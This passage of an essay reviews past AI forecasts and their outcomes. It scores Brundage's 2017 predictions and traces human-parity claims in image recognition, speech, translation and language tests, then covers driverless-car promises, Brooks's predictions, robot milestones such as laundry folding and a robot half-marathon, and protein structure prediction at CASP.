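At least one more milestone seems very likely to have been met. In February 2023 he ruled that AI could answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access, but could not write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The second ruling is hard to defend now. Whether the total reaches 18 depends mostly on the milestones for translation, speech, songs and robots, including the laundry, LEGO and 5-kilometre race tasks.

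Some of the ten can be challenged too. One required a program to explain the moves in any computer game that machines play well. Read strictly, "any" is very hard to satisfy, though the explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman". The rulings on open-ended questions and on questions with no definite answer also came early, when chatbots often made up facts. A judge who rejected these three would start from nine.

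### Brundage's list for 2017

No single person can go back and explain the mistakes in a survey median. Miles Brundage, whose essay on AlphaGo appeared before the Lee Sedol match, by contrast published his own list of forecasts with probabilities in January 2017 and marked them himself a year later. Seven of the eleven forecasts he counted came true (Brundage 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*).

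| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True |
| Much faster learning on Atari | 70% | True |
| Superhuman play in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | True |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
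| Superhuman play in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| An impressive advance in applying learning from one task to another | 70% | False |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| A top-three StarCraft competition program uses deep learning | 60% | False |

He reported a Brier score of 0.22, but his printed sum includes a twelfth forecast that he had said he would not count. Without it, the score is 0.21. The survey also scored 0.21, but on different questions, so the equal scores don't show who forecasts better.

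All four failed forecasts overestimated progress, though several of Brundage's forecasts had no upper limit and so could fail only by being too optimistic. Brundage attributed two of the failures, on speech and Montezuma's Revenge, to relying on a few optimistic experts. The StarCraft forecast failed narrowly, since the program in fourth place used deep learning.

His best forecasts came from extending trends on a graph. In 2016, the best median score across Atari games was about 150%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional tester is 100%. He projected 300 to 500%, and DeepMind's Ape-X reached 434%. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best result he knew of with resources comparable to theirs was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped him judge the results, said none of the three Atari score forecasts would have come true with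 equal computing power. Marking all three false would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% to everything.

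## 2015 to 2021: Human parity claims in images, speech, translation and language tests

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported that its program made fewer errors than a person on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition. Over the next six years companies made similar claims for transcribing telephone calls, translating news and answering questions about short texts. Human parity, the usual name for such a result, means that a machine scored as well as particular people on a particular test, so the date of parity depends on who those people were and how hard they tried.

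### Early forecasts about images

The easiest early forecast to check concerns CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that a program must sort into ten categories such as "bird" and "cat". In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy sorted 400 of the pictures himself and got about 94% right. The best program got about 80%. He thought this would be hard to improve on, because the 50,000 training pictures were too few to cover every kind of bird or every pose of a dog in the test. Still, he thought scores of 85 to 90% might be possible.

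He predicted that programs would label at most 90% of the pictures correctly, but didn't say when they would reach that ceiling. The best programs reached about 92% by September 2014 and 95% in 2015, within four years of his prediction. That year he added a note calling the prediction "way off".

His better-known essay, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), is more pessimistic but can't be scored because it gives no timeframe. It discusses a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to understand mirrors, scales, what the man can't see, and why the people behind him are laughing. Karpathy concluded that the field was "very, very far" from this kind of understanding. He doubted that more data and better training methods would be enough, and suspected that computers would need bodies and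 years of experience. He also regarded ImageNet as a narrow test, so falling error rates on it don't refute him. Showing the photograph to a current model would prove little, because the picture and his explanation of it have been online since 2012.

In the xkcd webcomic *Tasks* (24 September 2014), a programmer says she can check whether a photo was taken in a national park in a few hours, but to check whether it shows a bird, "I'll need a research team and five years." The joke is about how hard it is to tell easy problems from nearly impossible ones. Read as a forecast, it was already too pessimistic when it appeared, since that summer's ImageNet winner could name many kinds of bird. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, pointed out that the task had become trivially easy with several free tools. The comic's hidden caption gives an example of an overly optimistic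 estimate: in the 1960s, Marvin Minsky gave a couple of students a summer to make a computer identify objects in a scene.

### ImageNet from 2012 to 2015

The annual ImageNet contest gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train a program on. The program then made five guesses for each of 100,000 new photographs and was marked correct if any guess matched the label. The figures to 2014 come from the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last figure comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

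| Contest | Winner's error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |

The Toronto network won in 2012, and the runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. A trained person later achieved an error of 5.1%. Extending the trend at a constant percentage fall per year from the 2010 and 2011 results, before the change of method, would have put programs at that level in about 2029. The 2012 and 2013 results would have moved the date to 2016. Two years after the change, the 2013 and 2014 results would have given early 2015, which is when it happened.

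Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of human parity on ImageNet before it happened. ImageNet had no human score for comparison until September 2014.

That score came mostly from one person. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes building a web page that showed a photograph beside the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. He considered paying online workers or students to label the images, but even colleagues who knew the categories had error rates of 13 to 15%, so he did it himself. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. His error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same images. A second person, who had practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

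The organisers predicted that humans would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best programs. By their own figures this was already true, since Karpathy needed all three to win and his colleagues lost by a wide margin.

Five months later, the Microsoft paper *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's. His score was based on only 1,500 images, so chance alone could move it by about 1.1 points either way, and the result was closer to a tie than a victory. Later that year, the winning entry in the 2015 contest removed that doubt with an error of 3.57%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits that entry with the first win over humans, although the Microsoft paper came earlier.

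The 5.1% error rate called "human level" left room for people to do better. Karpathy wrote in February 2015 that human accuracy "is not a point" but depends on effort and expertise, and guessed that a group of dedicated labellers might reach an error rate of 3%. Two people had labelled the same 204 images, and at least one of the two was right on all but 2.4% of them, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

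### What the ImageNet comparison measured

Much of the test involved identifying dog breeds, of which it included more than 120. Karpathy made 37% of his errors by failing to tell apart similar animals, and another 24% by not realising that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while Karpathy made no errors of that kind. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

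The labels were also less accurate than people thought. The organisers estimated in 2014 that 0.3% were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues rechecked the contest's 2012 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Allowing five guesses offsets some of these problems. But where several answers are valid, a program trained on a million examples can learn which one the labellers tended to choose, which a person with 13 examples mostly can't do.

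If any valid label is accepted as correct, models reached parity with people at labelling images up to seven years after the 2015 announcement. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used this measure to compare models with the best human labeller from an earlier study, which had found people ahead. By 2022 two models beat that person's score of 97.4% across all categories, although people were still slightly better on objects, at 99.0%.

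Even so, image classifiers moved through the range of human ability quickly. Korzekwa estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* that they took at least 14 years to get from first attempts to the level of a human beginner, and three more, from 2012 to 2015, to pass the trained human. For most of that time, comparing programs with people would have shown almost no progress.

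### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a member of the Toronto team that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, extended the argument from photographs to medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by late 2021), then added that it might take ten (late 2026).

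The advice about training now looks wrong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American residency programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

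It is harder to settle whether programs now read scans better than radiologists, because the answer depends on the scan. A Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, with first results published in 2023, found that AI-supported breast screening detected at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. That is good evidence for one task, but radiologists still read the images in the trial. They also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so a program can outperform them on mammograms without replacing them.

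If "completely obvious" meant a 95% probability for the five-year date, and programs had not generally overtaken radiologists by then, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. It is unclear how much probability he meant to leave for the ten-year date.

### Speech: recorded telephone calls

In October 2016 Microsoft researchers claimed human parity in transcribing conversations. They tested their system on two sets of recorded American telephone calls. In the Switchboard set, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, people talk freely with friends and family. The measure was word error rate, which is the total number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken.

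To measure the human error rate, Microsoft put the calls through its ordinary transcription service without telling the workers it was a test. One professional typed out each call, and a second listened again and corrected the text. They made errors on 5.9% of words in Switchboard and 11.3% in CallHome. The program matched them on Switchboard and did slightly better on CallHome.

IBM measured human transcribers again and got lower error rates. Three professionals transcribed the calls, another person checked their work, and IBM reported the best result of the three, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's program, announced in March 2017, had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. By IBM's standard, neither company had reached parity on Switchboard, and programs were well behind people on the family calls in CallHome. In August 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard,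 equal to IBM's figure for people.

Both human figures are reasonable, but Microsoft measured what a customer would get from a routine transcription service, while IBM measured roughly the best that a careful transcriber could do. IBM also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the standard training recordings. CallHome is probably the fairer test for that reason, and the two human figures differ most on it.

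Neither set is a good test of accuracy in noisy rooms or across the full range of accents. Accuracy still varied greatly with the recording in 2025. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, which led a public leaderboard of English speech recognition in mid-2025, made errors on under 2% of words in clearly read audiobooks and about 10% in recorded meetings.

### Translation: Chinese news into English

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed that its program had matched professional translators at translating Chinese news stories into English. Bilingual judges saw one sentence at a time and rated how well the translation conveyed its meaning. The program's scores did not differ significantly from the professionals'.

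Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later in 2018 with professional translators as judges. The judges had no significant preference when they rated single sentences for accuracy of meaning, but they preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. A program that translates each sentence separately may translate the same name in two ways, or choose a pronoun that fits its own sentence but not the previous one, and judges cannot see these errors when they are shown only one sentence.

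Läubli and his colleagues also used only articles originally written in Chinese. About half of Microsoft's test consisted of English articles translated into Chinese, which the program then translated back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Antonio Toral and colleagues found in 2018 that the human translations were significantly better than the program's once they removed the translated articles from the test.

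The original result was therefore correct for Microsoft's test, but "parity with professional translators" was too broad a description. The 2025 report from WMT, the field's annual contest, was subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", which suggests that ordinary text had become a poor way to distinguish the best systems.

### The survey's speech and translation milestones

The researchers answered the 2016 survey a few months before the speech claim and two years before the translation claim. The table gives their answers under the first wording, the pooled medians that Grace and colleagues published, and Levermore's rulings.

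| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Pooled median, years | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | 7.8 | Met |
| Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a bilingual person with no translation training | 3, 7, 15 | 8 | Not met |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 5, 10, 15 | 9 | Not met |
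| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 3, 6, 10 | 8.2 | Not met |
| Learn to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films alone | 5, 10, 15 | 10 | Not met |

Microsoft's telephone result did not meet the transcription milestone, because the task required handling accents and background noise. If it had, the median forecast would have been almost ten years too late. Levermore judged that the milestone had been met by February 2023, at least three years before the median date under the first wording and about one year before the pooled date. The researchers had given it a 10% chance within five years, so they clearly underpredicted progress, though by much less than the headlines of 2016 implied.

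For translation, the survey set a lower human standard than Microsoft did but covered a far wider range of text. Microsoft's result could not meet the milestone because it covered only news, translated in one direction between two languages. The finding by Läubli and colleagues doesn't show that the milestone was unmet, because they compared the program with professionals and the survey asked about untrained bilinguals. Levermore's ruling that the task was still undone doesn't count against the forecast, as he made it a few months before the median date of mid-2023. Large language models have improved a great deal since then and have probably met the survey's standard for widely spoken languages, which would make the median wrong by perhaps a year or two at most.

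Under the first wording, the forecast date for reading aloud was mid-2026. In most tests of synthetic speech, ordinary listeners rate how natural it sounds, and a high rating does not show that an expert would fail to recognize the speech as machine-made.

### Language tests: Winograd, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question requires the test-taker to identify what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque expected that a program would need common-sense knowledge to answer such questions reliably, because grammar and word counts aren't enough to determine the answers.

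The 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge offered $25,000 for a program that answered 90% of its questions correctly, roughly what people achieve. The best entry got 58%, while guessing would get about 50%. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% on the standard set of 273 questions, using a language model that they had trained further on some 40,000 similar ones. The same model got only 79% on their new test, WinoGrande, from which they had filtered questions with give-away word associations, while people got 94%. Hector Levesque, who proposed the original test, was wrong that its questions could be answered only with common sense, so the 90% score does little to show whether the model had any.

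GLUE, a language test that researchers at New York University and elsewhere released in April 2018, averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model called XLNet had passed its human baseline of 87.1 by early July 2019, with a score of 88.4.

By then the same group had released SuperGLUE, a harder replacement made up of tasks on which people still far outperformed models. In May 2019 the best model was almost 20 points below the human score of 89.8. Google's T5 came within a point of that score in October, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed it with 90.3 in January 2021. Models had taken 20 months to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, only about six months longer than on GLUE.

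These human baselines came mostly from online workers who had read short instructions and practised on a few examples, while the models had trained on up to hundreds of thousands. DeBERTa also passed the human average on SuperGLUE while still trailing people on the Winograd task, which Levesque had designed to test common sense. It scored about 96% on that task, and people scored 100%.

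## 2015 to 2026: Driverless cars and robots that work with their hands

Carmakers missed their own target dates for self-driving cars even as language models passed one test after another. Most of those dates fell between 2017 and 2021. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, first let the general public ride with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in some suburbs of Phoenix. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

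### Promises for 2017 to 2021

Some of the best-known promises came from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and from four large carmakers.

| Who and when | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020" | 2020 |
| Musk, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 |
| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | "highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021" | 2021 |
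| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride-hailing, "in commercial operation in 2021" | 2021 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 |
| Musk, April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 |

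All seven dates passed without the promised result. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, keeps a longer list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true.

Musk's 2019 promise partly came true, about six years late. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision. Musk had also said that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. In November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register for driverless cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet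 just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla was aiming to deliver the first Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, to selected private buyers in December 2026, and only in five Texas cities.

These were company promises, not considered estimates. A chief executive who names a date is also selling cars, hiring engineers and raising money, and none of the seven promises came with a probability. They are weak evidence of what well-informed people privately expected. But salesmanship can't explain all of the error, because the researchers who answered the 2016 survey weren't selling laundry robots, and their forecasts were also too early. Brooks set out to be more cautious than the industry, and he now thinks he was too optimistic in most of his predictions about robots.

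### Paid rides in 2026

Progress since 2024 has been much faster. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and expanded from a couple of markets to 15, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 250,000 rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, so ridership rose fivefold in eleven months and then doubled in the next eleven.

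In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was "on track to serve over one million rides per week" by the end of the year (Waymo, 2026). If ridership had kept doubling every eleven months, it would have reached a million in about February 2027, so her forecast required slightly faster growth. Instead, growth seems to have slowed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to estimate about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, a record but only 8% above April. In early December Infobae still gave the national figure as "more than 500,000". The forecast will probably fail, though by far less than the promises of 2016.

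The service also has limits that a taxi with a driver doesn't have:

- **Area.** Cars carry passengers only inside a mapped zone in each city.
- **Freeways.** Waymo stopped using them in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began returning at the end of July. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that it announced a second withdrawal, from all US freeways, in November.
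- **Human help.** Staff in a control centre can tell a confused car what to do, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open.
- **Money.** The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on $372 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The division has other businesses too, so Waymo's own loss is unclear.

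People disagree about whether a car with remote helpers counts as driverless. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Waymo's cars were believed to need help every few miles. Californian data show a much lower rate of about one remote-assistance stop every 200 miles, or four per 100 rides, with 161,824 stops in the third quarter. The two figures may measure different things, since a count of stops could leave out questions that helpers answer while the car is moving. On either figure, nobody steers the car remotely for the whole trip, but Waymo still needs remote staff.

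### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of dated predictions and promised to mark them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Those on driving and AI include:

| Prediction | Date he gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to it in San Francisco in 2024 |
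| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 markets by late 2026 |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic, in his view |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door, in a laboratory | Not before 2025 | No demonstration by mid-2026, in his view |
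| A robot that gets around almost any US home, in a laboratory | Not before 2026 | No demonstration by mid-2026, in his view |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Still open |

His clearest miss is in the first row. He acknowledges that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described and came eight years before his date. Ford's date of 2021 was three years too early for that city, so the carmakers came closer than he did on this question, if another company's cars count towards their forecasts.

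Brooks files his San Francisco prediction under "hemming and hawing", his category for things that seem to have arrived early but depend on human help behind the scenes, rather than marking it as a clear miss. He argues that the industry had promised cars that needed no such help, which is a reasonable description of the promise. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he accepts taxis with remote helpers when he marks his 50-city prediction. That makes the 50-city prediction less likely to hold, so he isn't simply choosing the rules that favor him. Under the same rule, though, his San Francisco prediction is wrong by eight years.

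Brooks called his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early because he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had reached 15 cities by October. To reach 50, it would have to grow a little more than threefold in 2027, about as much as it did in 2026. Only cities among the 100 biggest count toward the total. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

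He has also been wrong about Tesla. In March 2025 he named Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the companies that would decide the future of driverless cars in the United States and said that "no one else matters". In January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". It began carrying the public in Austin that September. Tesla is still far behind Waymo. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* compares Tesla's claimed 10 million miles, some of them perhaps supervised, with more than 200 million for Waymo.

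The form of his predictions helps him, because "not before 2028" fails only if the event happens before 2028. Someone who names distant dates for everything will therefore look right for years. He gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score. He also marks them himself, so some rulings depend on his taste, including ones that go against him. For example, he says he was too optimistic about conversational agents with long-term context, although by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. His record is still more useful than most, since he fixed the wording in advance and hasn't changed it in eight years. The evidence for his judgement is strongest on household and delivery robots, where he gave late dates and has seen little progress.

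### Laundry, LEGO and the 5-kilometre race

The 2016 survey included three tasks for robots with bodies. Levermore ruled in February 2023 that robots could do none of them.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | Late 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 5, 10, 15 | Mid-2026 |
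| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 5, 10, 20 | Mid-2026 |

The race forecast turned out to be very good. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot by the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Fortune (2026) put the human record, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set in March, at about 57 minutes. The robot's average pace works out as

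50 min 26 s × (5 ÷ 21.0975) ≈ 11 min 57 s per 5 km,

and the human record for 5 km is about twelve and a half minutes. The course had more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026).

The winning robot ran autonomously. It hit a barricade and fell in the last stretch, and people helped it up, Smithsonian Magazine reported. This might disqualify it as a half-marathon winner, but it had already run far more than 5 km. About 60% of the robots ran under remote control, according to LBC. One of them finished faster than the winner, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the scoring rules favoured the winner because it was autonomous.

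The milestone came almost exactly ten years after the survey, as the median forecast predicted, though a strict judge might date it to 2025 because the survey asked about feasibility. Few people would have guessed this from the 2025 race, in which the best robot took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, or about 38 minutes per 5 km, a pace many amateur runners can beat. With this one, at least 13 of the 32 milestones have been met.

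The laundry forecast was too early, since Levermore's ruling came more than a year after the median date. Robots have improved since then. In October 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence released videos of a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes. The videos don't show whether the robot could keep up with a shop worker through a pile of unfamiliar garments, and this is still unknown. The researchers had given a 90% chance of success by mid-2026. If no robot was good enough by then, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

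The LEGO forecast is harder to judge because its median date has only just passed. It covers any LEGO set, including models with thousands of small pieces. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid companies had shown no robot handling several small objects at once in one hand, and that the robots in their videos usually grasped things with a slow pinch. He wasn't writing about LEGO, and a robot could build a set one brick at a time, but his description makes success by the median date look unlikely.

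### Why hands were slower than legs

A running robot repeats nearly the same stride thousands of times on hard ground. Its designers can refine the stride in a simulator, where a program tries small changes and keeps those that work. Engineers can simulate a foot striking a road accurately enough for this.

Cloth is much harder to simulate. A shirt can crumple into endless shapes, its layers slide over one another, and whether a fold holds depends on friction and on small forces at the fingertips. A robot that practises in an inaccurate simulation learns movements that fail on a real shirt.

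The alternative is to practise on real shirts, which is slow. AlphaGo had probably practised on a hundred million games. A robot that folded one shirt a minute, day and night, would need about 190 years to fold a hundred million. A company could run 190 robots for a year, but it would have to buy and repair them, and people would have to crumple the shirts again after each fold. Robots also can't learn from an existing archive the way language models learned from text. The internet has plenty of video of people folding clothes, but video doesn't record how hard they pressed or what they felt.

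Brooks thinks this missing information is the main problem. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots as if they were video game characters, with forces and inertia left out. He is confident that this will hold dexterity back until at least 2036, but less sure of his further claim that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. His present company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. But at the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted heads of humanoid companies, who have the opposite interest, saying their machines were mostly not yet useful. Brooks makes an exception for suction grippers, which have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles. This fits his argument, because the vacuum and soft rubber deal with the contact forces and the robot only has to choose where to place the cup.

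### One error in a thousand trips

Driving involves little delicate contact with objects, and a fleet of cars collects data on every trip. Progress on driverless cars was slow mainly because a mistake can kill someone, so the cars have to be extremely reliable.

Suppose a driverless car makes one serious error per 1,000 trips. Its makers invite journalists for 20 rides. The chance that all 20 go well is

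0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98,

so the demonstration will almost certainly impress them. Now suppose the company gives 500,000 rides a week, as Waymo does. The same car would make about 500 serious errors every week, and a commuter who rode twice a day would experience one roughly every 500 days. No city would allow it.

After twenty good rides, a passenger can't tell this car from one that is a thousand times safer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000 trips, the company needs about 3,000 consecutive trips without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. To show that it is below one in a million, the company needs about three million. Each tenfold improvement also requires finding faults that occur a tenth as often. A forecaster who saw a good demonstration in 2016 and assumed most of the work was done could easily have been wrong by several years.

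Waymo's actual record is far better than that of the car in the example. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California over 4.08 million rides, or about one per 20,000 rides. The state counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

A single serious failure can still end a driverless-taxi business. General Motors' company, Cruise, was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit. Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

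Laundry is different, because a robot that drops one shirt in 1,000 would still be a good product. The obstacle has been folding well and fast enough in the first place, which a forecaster who applied the lesson of driverless cars to every robot would miss.

Many driverless cars can also fail at the same time. When much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human first. Staff could normally answer these requests, but that day the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. Waymo paused the service and later said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with less hesitation.

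## 2016 to 2020: Protein structure prediction

In November 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of about two-thirds of the proteins in a blind test roughly as accurately as laboratories can measure them. The best earlier forecast had put this milestone in 2022, and only if an unusually fast trend continued. Very few other people had given a date.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's amino acid sequence from its gene, but measuring its shape, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Researchers have therefore tried for decades to compute the shape from the sequence.

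### A blind test every two years

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested these programs every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. Research groups receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to send in predicted shapes. Independent assessors then score the entries without knowing who made them. Nobody can look up the answers or train a program on them, which makes CASP scores more trustworthy than those of most benchmarks.

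The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and compare the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) describes, they work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, and average the four figures. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms are one or two apart.) If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is

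(60 + 80 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4 ≈ 84.

A random shape scores 20 to 30, according to the organisers' report on the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). Above 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the details are too. A score of 100 is practically out of reach because measured structures also contain errors. The report on the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), treats scores above 90 as competitive with experiment. A score of 90 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 Å.

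### Scores on the hard proteins

A program predicting a protein's shape can start from the known shape of a related protein, if there is one. CASP's hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable relative of known shape. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered the 2018 contest, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that accuracy on these proteins had been basically flat for about ten years before 2012.

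Scores started to rise when programs made better use of evolutionary data. Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded shape, since a change in one often needs a matching change in the other. For years, only about 20% of the contacts that programs ranked as most likely were correct. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which hosts CASP's results, reports 27% for the best group in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Better statistical methods produced most of the gain up to 2016, and neural networks produced the gain from 2016 to 2018.

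| Round | Best group's average on hard proteins | Average of the best entry for each hard protein |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | About 58 (AlphaFold) | 65.7 |
| 2020 | About 85 (AlphaFold 2) | About 85 |

The figures of 40 and 58 come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, where the blogger automatic-ally (2018) summarises AlQuraishi's essay. The right-hand column is higher because it uses the best entry from any group for each protein. By 2020 this made little difference, since other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets. The figure of 85 is approximate because it is the endpoint of the organisers' trend line for the most difficult proteins. About 75% of the free-modelling targets scored 80 or more, and about 30% scored above 90.

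Scores on the whole set, including easy proteins, were higher still, with a median above 90 in 2020, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

### Extending the trend from 2016 and from 2018

AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. He also thought the gain from 2014 to 2016 alone was about as large as AlphaFold's. A forecaster could therefore have extrapolated either a slow or a fast trend, both after 2016 and after 2018.

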